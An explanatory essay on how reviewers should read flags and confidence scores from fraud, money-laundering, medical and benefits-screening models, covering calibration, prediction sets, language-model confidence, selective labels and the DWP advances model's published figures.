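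Good evidence shows that most alerts don't lead to a SAR, but no official or scholarly count appears to support the claim that 95% of alerts are false. FinCEN wrote in 2020 that it lacked detailed information about the alert stages. The Bank Policy Institute's survey comes closest, finding that about 96% of alerts did not lead to a SAR, but it measures what banks did with their alerts, not whether the alerts were correct. An analyst may close an alert on a real launderer whose story sounded plausible, and a SAR may name an honest customer.

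### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank set its alert threshold according to staff numbers. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 money-laundering investigators. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank had set its monitoring software since at least 2009 to produce a certain number of alerts each month. It ran 22 different queries on its transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. An employee wrote that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

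The bank knew it was missing reportable transactions, because until April 2012 its investigators also reviewed samples from just below the caps. In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions in those samples had led to a SAR. Under the cost rule, stopping reviews at a 50% SAR rate makes sense only if missing a reportable transaction is no worse than one needless review. By comparison, about 4% of reviewed alerts at the banks in the lobby group's survey led to a SAR.

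Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the testing instead. It later reviewed its records, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014. It found that suppressed alerts had kept it from reporting over $318 million in suspicious activity, and it filed 1,528 SARs late. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank and later penalised its former chief operational risk officer $450,000. The bank's main regulator had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, so a shortage of reviewers was no defence.

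### Defensive reporting

A bank that fears such penalties has good reason to alert and report too much. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate's banking committee in 2018, Baer complained on the industry's behalf that examiners grade banks on things they can count, such as the number of alerts and SARs. According to INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, worries that institutions report any flagged activity they can't fully show to be legitimate. Analysts then have to prove that a payment is innocent, rather than show that it is suspicious, and they can rarely do so.

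Takáts (2006) models the problem formally in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. A single transaction is laundering with some probability below one half. The bank pays to monitor it and receives a high or low signal, which is more often right than wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting a legal transaction.

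Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal about 0.11%. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $100 and that the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. The bank will report whenever the expected fine is more than $100:

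- If the fine is below $120,000, the bank reports nothing.
- If it is between $120,000 and about $8.9 million, the bank reports only transactions with a high signal, and a report means an 8.3% chance of laundering.
- If it is above $8.9 million, the bank reports every transaction, and a report means a 1% chance, the same as the base rate.

The bank follows the cost rule but counts only its own costs, which are the expected fine for a miss and the paperwork for a false report. It leaves out the harm to innocent customers and the burden on overloaded investigators. With the highest fines, the reports carry no information, even though the bank still has its signal. A short report also can't convey how strong the suspicion was, so it loses the same information as a yes-or-no answer.

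Takáts recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report so that the bank bears some of the cost of false ones. He also argues that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government will investigate such laundering more intensively, which already makes failing to report it riskier for the bank, and a larger fine could lead the bank to report everything.

Takáts points out that American fines and reports had both risen over the preceding decade while prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. That fits the model, but a few national trends could have other causes. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a stronger test, using Bank of Italy data to compare how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks filed more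 reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

The Italian result is consistent with the model, in which banks need some pressure before they report at all. It suggests that these banks had been reporting too little, as U.S. Bank had. Even so, according to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), fear of defensive reporting led the United States and Europe to move from fixed reporting rules towards a risk-based approach. The INFORMS essay suggests going further by having each bank estimate the probability behind each case, report the cases above a threshold it has chosen, and keep the estimates to justify not reporting the rest.

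### A learned model in live use

Machine-learning systems can achieve much higher precision than rules, at least in the results that banks publish. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Singapore bank OCBC that flags suspected money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A language model turns the ten factors that most affected each score into a short written explanation for the analyst. In one month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled.

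This evidence comes from one month at one bank with three analysts, and the authors work for the bank. The analysts saw the model's explanation when they made their decisions, so their confirmations were not independent of it. The explanations were not fully reliable either. In a test on 20 confirmed cases, the three language models the bank tried sometimes exaggerated a factor's influence, occasionally tenfold.

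Zhang and colleagues set the alert threshold at a score of 0.8 because it gave the highest F1 score, a measure that ignores costs. They report that scores in this range matched the observed frequencies well, so the cost rule applies. Under that rule, a threshold of 80% would be right if a false flag were four times as costly as a missed mule, which is hard to believe when a false flag mainly takes up an analyst's time. Capacity is a better explanation, since the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and the analysts can investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues say that a lower threshold would produce more alerts than the analysts could handle.

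Nobody knows how many mules the bank misses. The reported sensitivity of 82% is based only on cases that somebody had reviewed. If just 1% of the 25,000 cases in a week were mules, there would be 250 of them, and the 89 confirmed among the 100 reviewed cases would be about a third of that total.

In Nahimana and Gaba's experiment, precision was far higher than sensitivity. They used synthetic data in which every laundering transaction was known. Their model also reached a precision of about 89%, but it flagged only 64 of the roughly 1,400 laundering transactions, a sensitivity of about 5%.

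## What does a confidence score say about uncertainty?

The cost rule works only if scores are true probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the claims scored 30% turn out to be fraudulent. A model with this property is calibrated. Calibration can be checked only across many claims, because a single claim scored 30% is either fraudulent or genuine.

### A worked example

To measure calibration, an office needs past claims for which it has both the score and the true outcome. Suppose it has investigated 1,000 claims, whatever their scores, and sorted them into five bins. (The numbers are invented, and fraud is much more common than in the earlier examples so that every bin has enough cases.)

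| Score | Claims | Average score | Frauds found | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 500 | 8% | 30 | 6% | 2 points |
| 20–40% | 200 | 30% | 40 | 20% | 10 points |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 54 | 36% | 14 points |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 50 | 50% | 20 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 32 | 64% | 26 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It multiplies each gap by the bin's share of all claims and adds the results:

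ECE = (0.50 × 2) + (0.20 × 10) + (0.15 × 14) + (0.10 × 20) + (0.05 × 26) = 8.4 points

This model is overconfident in every bin. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the errors, so a model whose scores were too low by the same amounts would also have an ECE of 8.4. The average also doesn't show that the gap is 26 points in the top bin, where reviewers spend much of their time.

This problem is worse when the condition being predicted is rare. Suppose a model scores 10,000 claims, giving 9,800 of them an average of 0.5% and the other 200 an average of 80%. If 40 of the low-scoring claims and 60 of the high-scoring ones are fraudulent, the ECE is only 1.1 points, which looks very good. But reviewers open the 200 high-scoring claims, and only 30% of those are fraudulent, compared with the 80% the model predicted. A vendor's ECE is of little use to a reviewer without the table row for flagged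 cases.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

The model in the five-bin table ranks claims fairly well. The fraud rate rises from each bin to the next, and the AUROC is about 78% if claims in the same bin count as ties. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Claims that used to score 90% would then score 45%, and 64% of them would still be fraudulent. Conversely, a model that gave every claim a score of 20.6%, the overall fraud rate in this sample, would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help anyone choose which claims to open.

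Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. The office can display 64% wherever the model produces about 90%, and 50% wherever it produces about 70%, without retraining the model. Fixing poor ranking requires better data or a better model.

Scores can match the fraud rates in an overall table exactly and still be too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose 200 claims score 30%, and exactly 60 of them are fraudulent. Employees made 100 of these claims, 18 of them fraudulent, and self-employed people made the other 100, 42 of them fraudulent. The score is 12 points too high for employees and 12 points too low for the self-employed, but the overall table shows no gap between the score and the fraud rate. A reviewer relying on the score would treat an employee and a self-employed claimant alike, although the self-employed claimant's claim is more than twice as likely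 to be fraudulent.

A separate table for each group would reveal the problem if there were enough cases. Rates in small bins can vary widely by chance. Among ten claims that each have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, it would be normal to find anywhere from one to five frauds.

### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

A model can give a claim a score of 50% for two reasons. It may have learned from thousands of similar claims, half of them fraudulent. Or it may have learned from almost none, in which case a few hundred more examples might move the score to 5% or 95%. A single score combines what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however many examples the model had.

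Developers can estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the same records. If all of them score a claim at about 50%, more records of the same sort probably won't help. If their scores run from 10% to 90%, the records contain too little about claims like this one. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same records can make the same errors.

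Uncertainty that is inherent for the model may not be inherent for a reviewer who can phone the cardholder.

Sometimes even complete information leaves the answer open. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires plasma cells of a certain kind to make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experienced specialists disagree about which cells count as plasma cells. Suppose a sample of 500 cells contains 48 clear cases and six borderline ones. The share is 9.6% without the borderline cells and 10.8% with them.

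In Gitau's example, the model gives a borderline cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being another type, and the software reports only the more likely answer. If it did that for all six cells, the pathologist would see that the patient was above the threshold but not how close the call was.

The training data can lose the same information. If three experts label each cell and only the majority label is kept, a two-to-one vote looks the same in the data as a unanimous one. If a model is well calibrated against these labels, its confidence scores reflect only how likely the panel's majority is to choose a label. Gitau argues for keeping the split vote as the label, so that the model can learn which cells experts disagree on.

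### Confidence about unfamiliar cases

A model often gives very high or very low scores to cases unlike anything in its training data, though people tend to expect middling ones. This happens because a typical classifier's score depends on which side of a learned boundary a case falls and how far from it, not on how many similar cases the model has learned from.

Suppose a simple model learned from payments of up to $500, and in that range the odds of fraud started at 1 to 99 and doubled with every extra $100. At $500 the odds are 32 to 99, a probability of 24%. For a payment of $2,000, the model applies the same rule, doubles the odds 20 times and produces a score of 99.99%, although it has no data on payments anywhere near that size.

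A fixed list of possible answers causes a similar problem, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. A model trained on five cell types will divide the 100% among those five even when the image shows a sixth type or a smudge on the slide. Gitau adds that deep neural networks for medical imaging tend to be overconfident, and that a user can't detect this from the output alone.

Some systems run a separate check on whether a new case resembles the training data. This check would catch the $2,000 payment but would be less effective against a fraudster who makes each payment look ordinary.

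### When scores go out of date

A model that was well calibrated when the office bought it may not stay so. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate, which the odds method can correct for. Suppose a model is calibrated for an office where 5% of claims are fraudulent, and a second office, where the rate is 1%, starts to use it. The odds of fraud before any evidence are 1 to 19 in the first office and 1 to 99 in the second, so correcting a score for the second office means multiplying its odds by 19/99, or about 0.19. A score of 50% there then means a 16% chance of fraud. The order of the claims doesn't change, so reviewers would notice only that there are more false flags.

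This correction assumes that fraudulent claims look the same in both offices, and that genuine claims do too. New equipment can make that kind of assumption false. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images, faint marks may show up in scans of both healthy and sick patients, and scores can rise even if the disease is no more common.

Fraudsters break the assumption on purpose. Once they learn that a bank blocks payments from abroad, they can send them through a local connection, so a feature that used to indicate an honest customer now also appears in fraudulent payments. This makes the model worse at ranking payments by risk, as well as less well calibrated. Relabelling the scores with new probabilities won't fix the ranking, so the model has to be retrained on examples of the new tactic.

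Staff also learn the true outcomes late. If cardholders take weeks to report a fraud, this month's calibration table describes an earlier month's fraud. Staff can monitor the scores without waiting, and a sudden jump is worth investigating. But they can't tell from the jump alone whether the cases have changed or the scores have become less reliable, as with the sepsis alerts that rose at the start of the pandemic.

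### Prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by listing every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method of building these lists, called prediction sets, so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, contain the right answer. For the bone marrow software it could work like this:

1. Developers set aside 99 cells of known type that the model has not learned from.
2. For each cell, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct type from 100%. The result is an error score, which is 5% if the model gave the correct type 95% and 80% if it gave it only 20%.
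3. They sort the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 70%.
4. For a new cell, the system lists every type that would have an error score of 70% or less, which means every type with a probability of at least 30%.

Gitau's borderline cell, at 52% and 48%, gets a list with both types. A cell with 95% for one type gets a list with only that type. If the model gives four types 25% each, the list is empty, which a pathologist should take as a sign that something is odd about the cell.

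The 90% comes from counting places in a ranking. If the new cell comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Even a poor model achieves 90%, but its lists are longer and less useful.

The guarantee is an average over all cells, so it may not hold for the particular cell a pathologist is looking at. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cells are easy to classify and 100 are hard. If the lists include the right type for 891 of the easy cells and nine of the hard ones, they are right for 900 of the 1,000 and meet the 90% guarantee, but the list for a hard cell has only a 9% chance of including the right type.

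The same weakness appears when a condition is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a system that listed only "genuine" for every claim would meet a 90% guarantee while missing every fraud. Developers can prevent this by running the procedure separately on past frauds and past genuine claims, provided they have enough confirmed frauds. The guarantee is still an average within each group, and it fails if new frauds no longer resemble the old ones.

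### Passing a case to a person

Gitau recommends abstention, which means that the system sends a case to an expert instead of answering when its confidence is below a set level. Developers choose the level by testing the system on past cases and counting how many it would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong.

If the system labelled the 1,000 claims in the five-bin table "probably genuine" when they scored below 20% and "probably fraudulent" when they scored above 80%, it would pass the 450 in between to a reviewer with no label. It would be right about 502 of the 550 claims it labelled, or 91%. But 18 of the 50 "probably fraudulent" labels would be wrong, because the model's scores are too high at that end. Abstention also doesn't help with unfamiliar cases that get confident scores, such as the $2,000 payment scored at 99.99%, which would never reach the reviewer as doubtful.

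The screen needs to show when the system has abstained. If it can show only a flag or no flag, a case the system could not assess looks the same as one it cleared. Epic's sepsis model can't reliably score patients before their first blood count, so the absence of an alert shouldn't reassure a nurse about a patient who has just arrived.

The cases passed to reviewers are also harder than average, so a manager who plans staffing from the time an ordinary case takes will give reviewers too little time.

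### How confident is a language model?

When a language model writes an assessment of a case, the assessment doesn't automatically include a confidence score. There are several ways to get one, and they can give different results.

The model produces text in small pieces and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. Reviewers rarely see these probabilities, but developers can use them to gauge the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and check the probability of "true". Confidence in a long report is harder to gauge because the probability of a sentence depends on both its wording and its facts.

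A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply, perhaps "80%", is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than the internal probabilities, although good prompts produced well-calibrated figures for short answers.

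One can also ask a model the same question ten times and count how many answers have the same meaning. Scattered answers are a good reason for doubt, but agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Similarly, ten assessments of a money-laundering alert may all recommend dismissal because the file is missing a document.

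Even well-calibrated confidence may not show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use that figure to decide what to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) is mostly 70–85%.

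In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time therefore has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer fewer than 400 and leave over 600 to people.

### Fluent prose as a cue

Most people judge a language model's confidence from its writing. To test how well that works, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 American participants to each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, participants saw the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the participants could not see.

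The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75–78%, depending on the model. The participants' AUROC was 59–60%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this, since the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right.

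In a second experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a concern for case review, where an assistant may write several paragraphs on every alert.

Participants gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers to the questions did not improve.

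Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so a fraud investigator or radiologist might do better on familiar material. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are long out of date. But the weakness came largely from how people read explanations, and newer models write at least as fluently.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of whether models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. A wrong answer loses points, but declining to answer does not. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business, and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

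The test's best-known figure is its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often the model guessed when it didn't have the right answer. A model with a rate of 50% gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not to half of all the questions.

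The table combines Artificial Analysis' current results with those in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores and exclude partial answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | "Hallucination rate" | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
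| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |

A reviewer who sees a model's answer needs the last column, just as a reviewer who sees a flag needs precision. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Claude Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it gets more questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong less often than either, but it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. Which model is preferable depends on whether the reviewer can look for an answer elsewhere.

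Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older set of questions, the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current set, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra but 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An organisation that updates its assistant should therefore measure the rate again.

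These results concern factual recall, but an assistant that reviews claims mostly works from the documents in the file, and it has to decide which ones to open and when to stop looking. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that current calibration tests, which are derived from measures such as ECE, miss many failures in this sort of work. For example, an assistant might report 90% confidence that an alert is harmless without opening the one account that would have shown otherwise.

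## What can a reviewer not learn from the cases on the screen?

A reviewer who works through a queue for a year can get a fair idea of the system's precision by counting how many flags were right. The reviewer cannot learn the system's sensitivity this way, because the frauds it missed never entered the queue. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which people learn the true outcome only for the cases that someone chose to examine. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they find out whether the applicants they accepted repay, but not whether the ones they turned down would have.

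### Two offices with the same queue

Suppose two benefits offices each screen 10,000 claims. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 450 | 450 |
| Frauds among the flags | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Frauds the system missed | 10 | 90 |
| All frauds | 100 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

Reviewers in both offices open 450 files and find 90 frauds. Office A's system misses a tenth of all fraud and office B's misses half, but the reviewers can't tell this from the files they open. The missed frauds are among the 9,550 claims in each office that nobody opened. If each office investigated 500 of those at random, office B would find about five frauds and office A probably one or none.

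Even the precision estimate depends on how accurately reviewers judge the cases. If they recognise three-quarters of the frauds they open, they will count about 68 instead of 90 and estimate precision at 15%.

Some missed cases come to light without anyone looking for them. A cardholder reports a strange payment, or a patient who never triggered a sepsis alert becomes visibly ill. Staff in a call centre or on another ward may hear about these cases instead of the reviewer, but the organisation can still count them. Benefit fraud and money laundering rarely have a victim who would complain about a particular case, so those misses stay hidden unless staff look for them, as U.S. Bank's investigators did when they sampled transactions from just below the alert caps.

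Retraining can make the blind spot worse. Suppose 50 of an office's frauds involve invented rents and 50 involve an undeclared partner, and the model catches 45 of the rent frauds but five of the partner frauds. The office then retrains the model on its own records and treats every unopened claim as genuine. The new model learns from 45 partner frauds labelled as genuine claims, so it will probably catch even fewer partner frauds. Reviewers won't notice, and precision may well go up.

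### Patients who never had the biopsy

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors are more likely to confirm the diagnosis of patients who tested positive, and researchers then evaluate the test only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a new test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 60% and its false positive rate is 10%. Doctors biopsy all 150 patients who tested positive. Because a biopsy is unpleasant, they biopsy only 85 of the 850 who tested negative, and find the disease in four of them.

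A researcher who has only the biopsy results sees 64 patients with the disease, 60 of whom tested positive, and reports a sensitivity of 94%. The biopsies also cover 171 healthy patients, 90 of whom tested positive, so the false positive rate appears to be 53%. Both figures are badly wrong, but the precision, 60 in 150, is correct because every patient with a positive result had a biopsy.

The researcher can correct the estimate by counting each biopsy that followed a negative test as ten, since it stands for ten patients. That gives 40 missed cases and brings the estimate back to 60%. But this works only if doctors chose those 85 patients at random, or for reasons the researcher can adjust for. If they picked the patients who looked most ill, they might find 15 cases instead of four. Multiplying by ten would then give 150 missed cases and make the test look much worse than it is.

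### Predicting the bill instead of the illness

Recorded outcomes can also mislead a reviewer, even when every case has one, because they are proxies, convenient measures used in place of what people care about.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to pick patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer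 and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a doctor who checked its scores against later bills would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many patients they included. The fault showed up only when the researchers compared the scores with a different kind of record, such as diagnoses and blood tests.

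A benefits office that trains a model on past refusals also relies on a proxy, because it uses its staff's decisions to stand in for whether claimants were honest.

### A model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can wait weeks for their first payment. In the meantime, they can ask for an advance, a loan they repay gradually out of later payments. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

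Advances attracted fraud on a large scale after applications moved online. According to a DWP data protection assessment, there were 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP had mainly responded by checking claimants' circumstances face to face, which became impossible in the pandemic. Since May 2022 it has also used a machine-learning classifier, trained on past advances, to score requests before payment.

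*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how the Department for Work and Pensions checks requests for Universal Credit advances. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who examines the evidence and approves or declines it. A refusal doesn't end the Universal Credit claim, and the claimant can ask for an advance again.

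The caseworker sees no score and doesn't know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a random selection of requests that the model rated as low risk. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of freedom of information requests to DWP, confirms that caseworkers don't know which these are.

Caseworkers can't defer to a score they never see, and the low-risk cases let the department see what the model misses. But caseworkers also can't learn even the model's precision from experience, because they don't know which of their cases it flagged. Only the department can work out how well the model performs, so everyone else depends on what the department publishes.

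### What counts as a correct referral

The fullest account is DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance.

When every refusal counts as a fraud, the model's measured precision depends on how strict the caseworkers are. Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests and 200 are fraudulent, so its true precision is 20%. Its measured precision would be 15% if a lenient team refused 150 requests, and 30% if a strict team refused 300. An honest claimant who can't find a document in time may be counted as a fraud, while a fraudster with good forgeries is counted as a false alert. The refusals are also used to train the model, so over time it may learn to predict what caseworkers refuse.

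DWP published its results as ratios between groups. A referral ratio of 2 means the model referred requests from that group twice as often as requests from the comparison group. The last column, calculated from the other two ratios, compares how often requests from each group were referred and then refused.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal once referred | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
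| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

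The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers were 42% less likely to refuse the older group once referred. This is good evidence that the model flags older claimants on weaker grounds. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is less alarming than it looks, because very few of them can claim Universal Credit and they made up only 0.1% of the data.

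DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for older groups, and has promised to retrain it. It considers a group's results good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, however far apart they are. By that test it was satisfied with the results for couples, but a referred couple was only a quarter as likely to be refused as a referred single claimant, which is a worse result than for people aged 55 to 65.

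The nationality result is harder to interpret. NAO concluded that the model over-refers non-UK nationals, as it does older claimants. Suppose each nationality group makes 10,000 requests, and the model refers 100 from UK nationals, of which caseworkers refuse 20. The published ratios then imply 227 referrals and 44 refusals for non-UK nationals, so a referral is about equally likely to be right in either group. There may be more fraud among requests made in the name of non-UK nationals, or the model may be missing more fraud among UK nationals. The first explanation would not show that real non-UK nationals are less honest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, as DWP stresses. To decide between the two explanations, a reviewer would need the number of missed cases in each group, which the assessment doesn't give.

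Referrals burden honest claimants in either case. In this example, the model refers 80 UK nationals and 183 non-UK nationals whose requests caseworkers later approve. The median delay is one day, but claimants also have to find and send extra evidence. And if caseworkers are more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, the model's referrals of non-UK nationals are less accurate than the ratio of 0.97 suggests.

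DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few referred claimants had answered its optional questions about the others.

### Can the model be 2.9 times better?

Ratios between groups don't show how often the model is right. The table above would look the same whether caseworkers refused half of all referred requests or one in twenty. The fairness assessment's main performance claim, that the model is "2.9 times more effective" at identifying fraudulent advances than random selection, is also a ratio.

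DWP explains that it takes a random sample of low-risk requests and combines it "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. It then divides the refusal rate among high-risk requests by the refusal rate in this mixed sample. If the mixed sample is simply half high-risk and half low-risk, the answer can't be 2.9. Let H be the refusal rate for high-risk requests and L the rate for low-risk ones. The mixed sample's rate is (H + L) ÷ 2, so

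ratio = 2H ÷ (H + L)

If H is 20% and L is 5%, the ratio is 1.6. Even if caseworkers approved every low-risk request, so that L was zero, the ratio would be only 2.

DWP must therefore have calculated something else. It may have weighted the two halves by their true shares of all requests, though the assessment mentions no weighting. "Equal proportions" may mean that it sampled the same fraction of each group, say 1%, which would make the sample resemble requests in general. Or it may have compared high-risk requests only with low-risk ones.

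The most natural reading of the 2.9 figure is as a comparison with the average request. If a department picks 2% of requests at random, it finds about 2% of those that caseworkers would refuse. If its picks are 2.9 times as likely as random ones to be requests that caseworkers would refuse, it finds about 5.8%. On this reading, the model's sensitivity is 2.9 times the share of requests that it refers.

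DWP keeps that share secret, but the age ratios limit how large it can be. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the requests from people over 65. It referred them 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, so it referred at most 2% of requests from the younger group. The other ratios limit referrals to 5.7% for people aged 55 to 65 and to less for everyone younger. Since the 35-to-44 group was the largest, the model can't have referred more than about 4% of all requests.

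On this reading, the model found at most about 12% of the requests that caseworkers would have refused if they had seen every request. Comparing high-risk requests only with low-risk ones would lower that maximum to 11%. Other fraud controls may catch some of those the model missed.

Precision is still uncertain. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department's most senior official wrote that caseworkers had refused around 7,000 requests identified by the model over three years, or about 2,300 a year (Schofield, 2025). *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year. Combining these figures gives a rough range for precision.

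| Share of requests referred | Referrals a year | Precision | Sensitivity | Refusable requests missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 23% | 3% | 78,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 12% | 6% | 38,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 6% | 12% | 18,000 |

Every row fits the published figures. With an average advance of about £570, the missed requests would be worth between £10 million and £45 million a year. DWP's estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million, so it doesn't narrow the range.

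### Under £5 million in three years

Schofield put the model's direct savings over the three years at less than £5.0 million, and the NAO put them at £4.4 million. DWP can't say what the model cost, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) that the savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

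DWP's fairness assessment credits the model with contributing to "more than halving" fraud on advances, but this is hard to confirm. Estimated fraud had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, before the model went live, and that range overlaps heavily with the latest estimate. Schofield attributes most of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole. The model may also deter people from attempting fraud, which a count of refusals would miss.

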